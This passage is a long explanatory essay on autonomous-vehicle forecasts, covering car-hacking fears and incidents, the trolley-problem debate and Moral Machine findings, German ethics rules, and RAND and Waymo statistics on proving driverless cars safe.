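By then the public was already worried about hacking. *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015) reports a July 2014 survey with 4,886 usable responses from 109 countries. Of five possible worries about fully automated cars, respondents were most concerned about hacking and misuse and least concerned about privacy. The sample was far from representative, since the respondents were mostly men who answered on a crowdsourcing site for 30 cents each.

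Sivak and Schoettle (2017) surveyed 519 American adults for *Cybersecurity Concerns with Self-Driving and Conventional Vehicles*. Their questions were more useful because they included ordinary cars for comparison. The table gives the percentage who were "extremely concerned" about each possibility.

| Possibility | Ordinary cars | Self-driving cars with controls | Self-driving cars without controls |
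|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers cause crashes | 10.2 | 16.6 | 33.4 |
| Hackers disable many vehicles at once | 11.4 | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Hackers disable the main traffic-management system | 12.4 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| Terrorists hack a car to use as a weapon | 9.8 | 16.4 | 29.5 |
| Hackers get data on travel patterns | 7.7 | 12.9 | 21.6 |
| Hackers get other personal information | 8.9 | 13.7 | 21.0 |

Respondents worried least about ordinary cars, although the hacked Jeep was one, and they worried more about hackers causing crashes than stealing data. As a forecast of hacking over the next decade, that ranking was nearly the reverse of what happened. But respondents were rating their concern, not the probability of each attack, and people may reasonably worry more about an unlikely crash than about the likely theft of their address.

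### What attackers did instead

At least one person had already attacked a large number of cars remotely, five years before the Jeep demonstration. In 2010 a laid-off employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, broke into the system the dealer used to keep cars from starting when customers missed payments. He disabled more than 100 cars and set off their horns. People missed work and had cars towed, but nobody was hurt, because the system could not stop a moving car.

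Takeovers of moving cars are much rarer. Auto Express' *Is car hacking real?*, from 2026, cited the Jeep as an isolated incident and found little evidence that such attacks had become more common since. The Jeep's driver had agreed to the test. An attack from the last few months might not be public yet, and an older one could have gone unnoticed, because a crash recorder can show that the brakes failed to engage without showing who or what interfered. After the journalist Michael Hastings died in a high-speed crash in Los Angeles in 2013, the former US counterterrorism official Richard Clarke said the crash was consistent with a car cyberattack, but police found no sign of foul play. No malicious takeover has been confirmed, and the true number is probably zero or very small.

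Thieves, by contrast, have made heavy use of weaknesses in car electronics. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes thieves who tap into a car's internal network and imitate the signals of a genuine key, and social media challenges that taught teenagers to steal particular models, which often ended in crashes and deaths. The best-known case involved Kias and Hyundais whose security flaw was the lack of an electronic immobiliser, and the thieves drove these cars themselves rather than controlling them remotely. By February 2023 NHTSA had linked those thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

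Other criminals attacked the companies. In 2025 they stole Renault customers' names, addresses and vehicle details from a firm that processed the carmaker's data. The same year, ransomware shut down Jaguar Land Rover's computers and stopped its production for about six weeks. Owners could not get their cars serviced because the attack also disrupted bookings and the supply of parts. Auto Express called the attack the most expensive cyberattack in British history.

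The security firm Upstream counted 633 public reports of automotive cyber incidents over roughly the decade to 2020, more than 200 of them in the final year, according to Cybersecurity Ventures' *Hacking Into Cars*. Attackers most often targeted servers, keyless entry and phone apps. Upstream sells protection against such attacks and its total mixes very different events, so the list of targets is more informative than the growth in reports.

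Robotaxis have attracted pranks and vandalism. In 2025 about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time, and the company stopped offering rides nearby until morning. In 2022 hackers sent dozens of human-driven Yandex taxis to one address in Moscow and caused a traffic jam. Activists in San Francisco found in 2023 that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Crowds burned a Waymo there in 2024 and several more in Los Angeles in 2025. None of these people needed to break into a car's software, which supports Lin's point about easier means.

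Meanwhile researchers kept showing that harmful attacks were possible. In 2016 a team from the Chinese company Tencent remotely applied the brakes of a Tesla from 12 miles away. In 2024 another group found a flaw in a Kia website that would have let them track and unlock millions of cars using only the licence plate numbers. Both groups told the manufacturers, who fixed the flaws.

### Four explanations for the missing attacks

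Lack of motive is the simplest explanation. Paul Wooderson, chief cybersecurity engineer at the testing firm Horiba MIRA, told Auto Express that most criminals want money and have little to gain from making cars crash. The record of attacks fits this well, since criminals went after things they could sell or hold to ransom.

The best evidence for it comes from flaws that stayed open for years. Fiat Chrysler's recall covered models going back to 2013, so some cars had been on the road with the flaw for more than two years. General Motors took almost five years to completely fix the flaw that the university researchers had reported to it in 2010, which affected millions of cars. No one is known to have maliciously taken over a car through either flaw, and better security cannot explain that. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because few outsiders knew about the flaws. A jealous ex-husband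 or a hostile government might also have motives other than money for crashing a car.

Another possibility is that attacks were too hard to scale. Miller and Valasek were leading specialists who had spent years learning how cars work, and a method that works on a Jeep usually fails on a Toyota. That could deter someone who wanted to cause widespread damage, but it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have used the method against one chosen victim. Attackers also don't always have to break into cars one by one. Consumer Watchdog (2019) pointed out that demonstrations had always involved a single vehicle, while the cars' network connections created many routes to a whole fleet. The Austin attacker needed only a working login, and the Kia flaw was in a website.

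The scarcity of driverless cars only partly explains the absence of the expected attacks. Britain alone had more than 19 million connected cars by one 2023 estimate, and the Jeep demonstration suggests that attackers could have harmed people through such cars. Scarcity can explain why nobody has hijacked a moving car with no driver aboard, or blinded a robotaxi's sensors with the cheap laser that Cummings described. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (2026) that Texas had only 988 registered Waymos and 420 self-driving Teslas in early September 2026.

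The remaining explanation is that people acted on the warnings. A warning that fails to come true for this reason is self-defeating, and counting it as a mistake would penalize the forecaster for being useful. There is plenty of evidence that people did act. General Motors created the post of cybersecurity chief in 2014, as Fortune (2014) reported in an article that warned of attackers stalling cars in traffic or steering them off the road. Fiat Chrysler fixed the Jeep's flaw within days of the publicity. Tesla took about ten days to fix the flaw that Tencent found, using an over-the-air update. By the time Miller and Valasek (2025) looked back on their demonstration in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, at a security conference, both worked for General Motors.

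Governments acted more slowly. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to detect and respond to attacks. The European Union applied it to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024, so it can't explain the first seven years without an attack. It also can't directly explain the absence of attacks in the United States, which does not apply the regulation. An American rule of January 2025 bans certain Chinese and Russian software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, but sets no general security standard.

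The fixes were also incomplete. In 2015 the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical controls from systems that connect to the outside world. Consumer Watchdog complained in 2019 that the industry patched individual holes and ignored the underlying design problems. Ten years after the Jeep hack, *Connected and Exposed* (2025) still called for separate networks inside the car and checks on whether commands are genuine.

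A warning was self-defeating only if people acted on it and the harm would otherwise have occurred. It is well documented that people acted on the warnings about car hacking, but whether the attacks would otherwise have happened is mostly guesswork. Without the second condition, forecasters could excuse any failed prediction of disaster. On the present evidence, lack of motive is probably the main reason ordinary cars saw so few attacks over the decade, and the fixes helped by closing the routes that researchers had made public.

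Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers had little to gain | Carmakers' records show few serious attempts, even against old and poorly protected cars |
| Attacks were hard to scale | Attackers harm single cars or single models but fail to reach others |
| Few driverless cars existed | Attempts on robotaxis rise as the fleets grow, while attempts on ordinary cars stay flat |
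| Warnings led to fixes and rules | Records show many attempts that failed, and attackers succeed more often against cars built before the rules |

Some of this evidence already exists, because Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report at least once a year to the authorities that approve their vehicles, including on new attacks. If the authorities published even the yearly totals of serious attempts, outsiders could tell whether a fleet was withstanding frequent attacks or not being attacked at all.

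### What ten years without an attack can prove

Suppose that each year has the same probability, *p*, of at least one harmful remote takeover somewhere in the world, and that the years are independent. The probability of ten years without one is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

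A decade without an attack is therefore compatible with an annual probability of up to about 26%. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one attack in the next ten years. At about 7% a year, a decade without an attack would be as likely as not. Counting from July 2015 gives a little over eleven years and lowers the limit only to about 23%. Lowering it to 1% would take nearly 300 years without an attack.

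These figures are upper limits, so the annual probability may be lower than 26%. Someone with good reason to think attackers lack a motive could sensibly put it much lower, but the quiet decade alone doesn't justify doing so.

Counting cars instead of years gives a stronger result, but it is reliable only when harms strike cars more or less independently. If 19 million connected cars go a year without an attack, the same method gives an upper limit of about one attack per 6 million cars a year. The calculation works for harms such as burst tyres, because each car is a separate test, and it works tolerably well for attackers who pick out individual victims.

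Counting each car that has not been hacked as separate evidence of safety fails for an attack on a whole fleet. The cars in the Jeep recall shared a flaw, so they were all vulnerable at once, and Fiat Chrysler protected them as a group. They were closer to one test of whether someone would exploit that flaw than to 1.4 million tests. The same is true of a robotaxi company that runs the same software in every car. Another thousand cars would increase the damage an attacker could do but provide almost no further evidence that no one will attack.

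Rare attacks on whole fleets also make the past a poor guide to average harm. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 1,000 people, the average would be ten deaths a year, yet about nine decades in ten would pass without an attack. Assuming a constant probability also favors the optimists, since both the number of driverless cars and the tools available to attackers have changed a great deal since 2015.

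### The case that the danger is only delayed

People who still expect a serious attack can point to the rapid growth of robotaxi fleets. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) says the car industry's most important problem is preventing fleet-wide attacks, or at least limiting their consequences. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking was the biggest risk for robotaxis. But the consequence she described was that malicious software might force the cars to stop until engineers had dealt with it. She also thought well-supported self-driving cars could be five or even ten times safer than human drivers.

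Larger fleets also give criminals more motive to attack. A criminal gains little by crashing a stranger's car, but a robotaxi company loses income every hour that its cars stand still, so it might pay a ransom to get them moving. Wooderson suggested that attackers could make an entire fleet unavailable, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows that criminals can already halt a car company's operations. The most likely first attack on a robotaxi fleet would therefore strand the cars, as accidental failures have already done. This would be expensive and could block ambulances, but it would be far less serious than the deliberate crashes that people feared in 2015.

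Governments are harder to predict. Wooderson said that hostile states were "definitely a consideration", and Britain's Ministry of Defence has warned staff not to discuss sensitive matters in its own cars. A government that had found a way to disable another country's cars would have good reason to keep it secret until a war. Peacetime years without such an attack therefore provide very little evidence about this threat, and a fair forecast would have to estimate the risk if a conflict occurred.

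AI may make attacks easier. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop, though the warning was about cyberattacks in general, not cars. If would-be attackers left cars alone because they lacked the skill of people like Miller and Valasek, AI that supplies that skill would remove much of that protection, and the past decade is a poor guide to the next. If they had nothing to gain from crashing a car, AI changes less, except for the few people who wanted to hurt someone and didn't know how. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but carmakers still have to get the repairs into vehicles that stay on the road for ten or fifteen years.

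## Whom the car should hit in an unavoidable crash

Around 2015, philosophers, psychologists and journalists asked whether a self-driving car that was working properly should kill its own passenger to save other people. Transport researcher Noah Goodall describes a typical version in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car can't slow down enough for the child to survive. The usual alternative is to steer into the tunnel wall, which would kill the passenger.

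The puzzle adapts the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track with five workmen or turn onto a track with one. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that Foot and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem, took it for granted that turning the tram was acceptable. They wanted to explain why other ways of killing one person to save five, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the tram, seem wrong. The German jurist Josef Kohler wrote about a car that couldn't stop as early as 1915, but he asked whether a court should punish the driver afterwards, whereas a programmer has to choose a rule before anyone is in danger.

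### The car people approved of and the car they would buy

The best-known evidence on public attitudes comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The paper reports six online surveys of Americans, run between June and November 2015.

| Survey | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
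| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, with a family member aboard: 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised deaths, 50 for one that protected its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality and 33 for buying |
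| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying: 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths, 59 if it did not |

Most participants wanted other people to drive cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but preferred for themselves a car that would protect its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore predicted that few people would choose the first kind if both were on sale. They also predicted that making the first kind compulsory might put off so many buyers that more people would die from the delay in adopting safer cars than the rule would save.

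The gap in the surveys is large, but the sales forecast is much less certain. Participants rated a car that nobody sold, just after reading a scenario in which they died in it. A real buyer would also think about price and overall safety, and might never learn how the car would handle such a crash. The researchers cautioned that attitudes so early in a debate might not last.

### The Moral Machine

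In June 2016 the same three researchers and several colleagues opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge such crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car whose brakes have failed can either kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

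Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

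The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. The design also forced them to favor one side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat people equally in a 2020 study, most participants chose it for traits such as age and sex. Kirchmair notes that participants still preferred to save more lives. He also reports that Bonnefon has since explained that the team brought up personal traits to show the danger of relying on public intuition alone.

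Awad and colleagues predicted that life-threatening dilemmas would "inevitably" emerge, though they said it was extremely hard to estimate how often. They also predicted that if policymakers gave children no special status, there would be a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrificed children in such a dilemma.

### Looking for a real case

The published findings on the two most closely studied crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, do not describe a car choosing between victims. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it could not have compared her life with anyone else's.

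This is weaker evidence than it seems, because crash reports mostly record what a car did and seldom list the options its software rejected. Human drivers are no easier to study because, as Awad and colleagues pointed out, drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one.

Human drivers occasionally face something like this dilemma. In March 2015 a bus driver on a mountain pass in South Africa swerved to avoid two cyclists. The bus overturned and three passengers died, according to Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* Police talked of prosecuting the driver.

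A 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, is a closer case for self-driving cars, though a human was driving. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes how a test driver took control when a car to the left moved toward his lane. He steered quickly into the right lane and hit a motorcyclist he hadn't seen. According to Waymo's simulation, its software, which was tracking both vehicles, would have slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane. A company's simulation of its own product deserves some caution, but the example is useful. The driver seemed to face a choice between two collisions only because he had missed the motorcyclist and the option of slowing down.

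In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the child's injuries were minor. The tunnel puzzle also begins with a child suddenly in the car's path, but at that speed braking was enough to make the crash survivable.

Google engineer Andrew Chatham said in August 2016 that the company's cars had never had to choose between victims, and that such a situation would usually mean the car had made a mistake a few seconds earlier. He said the right response would almost always be to "slam on the brakes" (quoted in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016)). A few million miles of testing could not show that the dilemma was rare enough to ignore, but his point about earlier mistakes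 doesn't depend on the mileage.

### Why the car can usually brake

For the dilemma to arise, a car must be too close to stop but still far enough away to steer around the person. Simple physics shows how narrow that range is. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* can brake or accelerate sideways at *a* = 7 metres per second squared, and has to move *y* = 2 metres sideways to miss someone. It then needs these distances:

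- to stop: *v*² / 2*a*
- to swerve: *v* × √(2*y* / *a*)

| Speed (mph) | Distance to stop (feet) | Distance to swerve (feet) | Time to cover the difference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29 | 28 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 75 | 44 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 229 | 78 | 1.5 |

At 40 mph, a car can brake in time to avoid a person who appears more than 75 feet ahead, but it can't swerve in time to avoid one who appears less than 44 feet ahead. Swerving can save someone braking would not only if the person appears between those distances, which are half a second apart at that speed. The car's reaction time adds the same distance to both figures. The range almost disappears at city speeds and is much wider on highways, where there are fewer pedestrians.

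Even when a car is too close to stop in time, braking makes the crash much less severe. If a person appears 60 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, full braking cuts the impact speed to about 18 mph, which most pedestrians survive. The puzzle also requires someone to be in the path of the swerve, and software that can detect this and predict who will die. A car with sensors that good would often have detected the danger earlier and slowed down. The Moral Machine's scenarios avoided these difficulties because the brakes had failed and visitors were told exactly who would die.

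*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the wider literature, came to similar conclusions. It cites arguments that the dilemmas are unlikely on real roads, hard to detect and too hard to respond to reliably. It also found that industry reports discuss them comparatively little.

### How ordinary driving divides the risk

Bonnefon and colleagues had called their scenarios unlikely from the start. They replied that unlikely events are bound to happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them. This is a good reply. If a dilemma came up once in a billion miles, 4,000 robotaxis driving 60,000 miles a year each would face one about every four years. If driverless cars drove all of the more than 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, they would face about 3,000 a year. The lack of reported dilemmas so far is compatible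 with a rate of one in a billion miles.

The best defence of the ethical question comes from ordinary driving rather than dramatic crashes. When a driverless car passes a cyclist on a road with oncoming traffic, moving further out makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's own passengers and the people in oncoming cars at slightly more risk. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* gives a similar example, in which a car must position itself between a lone cyclist and a car with four people in it.

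Almost every time a self-driving car passes a cyclist, the pass ends safely. But suppose giving the cyclist extra room lowers the chance of hitting them by one in 100 million and raises the chance of a head-on crash by the same amount. Over a billion passes, the extra room would prevent ten collisions with cyclists and cause ten head-on crashes. The programmer who sets the clearance is deciding which group gets hurt, without knowing who any of these people will be.

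In a patent, Google described making such trade-offs by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by a number for how bad it was. According to the cycling news site road.cc, the patent's example used 5,000 for being hit by a truck that blocked the car's view, 20,000 for a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. If a cyclist counted the same as a pedestrian, the car in my example should move over unless doing so caused more than five head-on crashes for every cyclist it avoided. Google used the numbers only to illustrate the method, but any real system of this kind would need numbers too, and they can't be chosen on engineering grounds alone.

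Speed raises the same problem. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* points out that a slower car could have braked in time, and that the only way to avoid all risk is to leave the car at the dealership. Someone has to decide how much danger to accept to reduce delay, and for whom. Human drivers make this tradeoff by habit, each a little differently, whereas a robotaxi company can apply one setting to its whole fleet. Some critics of the trolley problem agree that the ethical questions lie in such routine choices. A 2018 World Economic Forum article argued that mundane situations such as crosswalks raise the hard questions and that extreme ones are a distraction.

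*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that cars need to do more than react ethically in rare emergencies, and stresses the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. It describes an earlier system that scores possible paths by several principles, including minimizing total risk and protecting whoever is worst off. These principles can conflict. For example, one path might give a cyclist three chances in a million of serious injury and a passenger one, while another gives the cyclist two and a half and the passenger two. The first path has the lower total risk, but the second is safer for the cyclist, who is in more danger than the passenger on both paths.

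*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds that the risk depends on whose point of view the software uses. A pedestrian doesn't know what the car will do, so a manoeuvre the car calculates to be safe may look dangerous from the crosswalk. The researchers built a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, and it drove cautiously when others would find its actions hard to predict. Such papers show what is possible but are not evidence of how commercial robotaxis make these trade-offs.

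### What companies and governments decided

In late 2015 Chris Urmson said Google's cars tried hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then things that don't move. He said the cars could not judge one person's worth against another's, such as a convict's against a nun's, according to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*.

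In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive said the company's self-driving cars would put passengers' lives before those of bystanders, according to a newspaper editorial archived by News Sniffer. The parent company, Daimler, soon denied that this was its policy and said that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh human lives.

Germany was the first country to issue official guidelines. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its main rules on crashes were these:

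- Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising in the first place, for example through defensive driving and better brakes.
- Cars must put human life before animals and property.
- Nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition.
- Cars must not offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
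- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

The ban on using age conflicts directly with Moral Machine participants' preference for saving the young. The rule on numbers is harder to interpret. The commission compared programming that lowers everyone's risk to compulsory vaccination, which is in each person's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people were already in imminent danger and the car could only limit the number of deaths.

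German lawmakers left that disagreement unresolved. Kirchmair explains that the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life first and ignores personal characteristics. The law neither bans weighing victims against one another nor requires cars to save the greater number. A 2022 decree added the "Mercedes rule", which forbids cars from prioritising their passengers' safety over other people's. Kirchmair thinks the law still leaves manufacturers too much freedom and should cover minimising harm in more detail.

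In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) likewise declined to give a solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public, according to Kirchmair. A Stanford researcher took a more practical approach in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), arguing that the existing social contract between road users should apply to automated cars too.

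The forecast that a law requiring self-sacrifice would put off buyers remains untested, because Germany did not require it. Robotaxis have also made the forecast less relevant for now, because their passengers don't buy the car or choose its programming, and they ride in it for only a few minutes at a time. The gap between the car people approve of and the car they would buy could matter more if manufacturers start selling driverless cars to private owners.

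## Whether driving could prove the cars safe

The settings that programmers choose for speed, clearance and braking affect how often the cars crash. At the 2016 Senate hearing, Cummings doubted that anyone could yet measure this, citing RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Reaching 275 million would not settle whether they are safe, partly because they had already been in two fatal crashes.

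### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the human record. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their method is the same as for the decade without a hacking attack, with miles in place of years. If human drivers have a chance *R* of covering one mile without a death, they have a chance *R*ⁿ of covering *n* miles without one. For confidence *C* that a fleet is at least as safe, that chance must fall to 1 − *C*:

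*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, *C* is 0.95 and *R* is 0.9999999891:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Over 275 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths on average, but about one time in twenty they would, by chance, be involved in none.

The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Driving these distances would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, not how safe it is. Estimating its death rate to within 20% requires data that include (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred.

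| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer really is safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock converted the miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5, 400 and 500 years to drive the three distances calculated for deaths. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and needed other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

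The columns for injuries and crashes got much less attention, and Cummings quoted only the figure for deaths, but a small company could drive the few million miles listed in those columns. The distance needed also depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 215 billion miles to confirm a 5% improvement and 11 billion to confirm a 20% improvement. Their formula gives roughly 1.1 billion for 50%. Driving might therefore never prove that a car is safer than people if the improvement is slight, but it could do so fairly soon if the improvement is large, at least for injuries.

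Waymo agreed with much of this when it published its first detailed crash record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard. The company considered that enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, but noted that detecting differences in severe crashes would take more miles because they are rarer.

### Why only 100 cars?

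Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, criticized the fleet assumption on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but called the 400 years "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover that distance in 14 years.

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as many as the 100 cars in RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion would take 42 years. If Waymo increases its mileage fivefold, in line with its reported plan for 20,000 cars, 8.8 billion miles would take eight or nine years.

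This doesn't refute the main conclusion, though, which was about proof *before* release. Nobody is going to build 100,000 driverless cars and keep them from the public while they gather evidence. Waymo's cars gathered their miles while carrying passengers past pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. Waymo had driven very few miles without a human driver when it opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. Its cars drove about 74,000 such miles in Phoenix that year, about 0.03% of RAND's minimum for deaths.

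Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's in London, defended RAND in the same exchange, but thought the argument left out the evidence developers gather first by testing the parts, running simulations and reviewing the design. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had argued in 1993 that driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already had. If someone thinks the cars are equally likely to be as deadly as human drivers or ten times safer, six million miles without a death should raise their confidence that the cars are safer from 50% to just under 52%. Almost all their confidence at release would therefore have to come from other evidence.

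Some of the other methods have since appeared. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A test like this can cheaply catch a bad system before it reaches the street. It is much less able to show that a good system is safer than human drivers, because the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

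### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

A driverless fleet's crash rate means little without a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo publishes both, and the way it builds the benchmark determines much of the result:

- It takes police records of crashes, and official estimates of miles driven, from the counties where its cars operate.
- It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
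- It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A small fleet mostly collides with outsiders, so a count of crashes would make it look about twice as bad as the people around it.
- It raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
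- It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports it must send NHTSA. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault, and injuries count even if the injured person was in another vehicle. For serious injuries, the company checks police reports.

Waymo publishes the size of each reduction, which is enough to calculate the approximate totals in the first three rows of the table. The mileage runs to June 2026.

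| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
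| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The top row is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. By chance, the count could easily have been one or seven. If the 58 is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. The result for all injuries is based on many more crashes, so chance affects it much less.

### Studies by insurers and outside researchers

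Waymo's researchers have put their method through peer review twice. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results. Across 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. Boing Boing (2025) reports that this paper found an 85% reduction in serious injuries. Peer reviewers can catch a bad method, but they don't audit the company's mileage data.

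The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those for human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general and bodily-injury claims 92% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against only the newest human-driven cars, which have automatic braking and similar features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's better record is not merely a result of having newer cars. Because liability claims depend on who is responsible, the reductions also suggest that Waymo's cars cause few crashes as well as being in few.

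The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by filtering the companies' crashes instead of raising the human rate. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that in 78% of them, a reasonable person would not have called the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

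That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind about 40% less often, which is evidence against the theory that their erratic braking causes people to run into them, though there were barely enough crashes to tell. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but with so few crashes the true difference could be anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

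*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by measuring only each crash type's share of all crashes. Shares can't give a crash rate, but the pattern is consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections.

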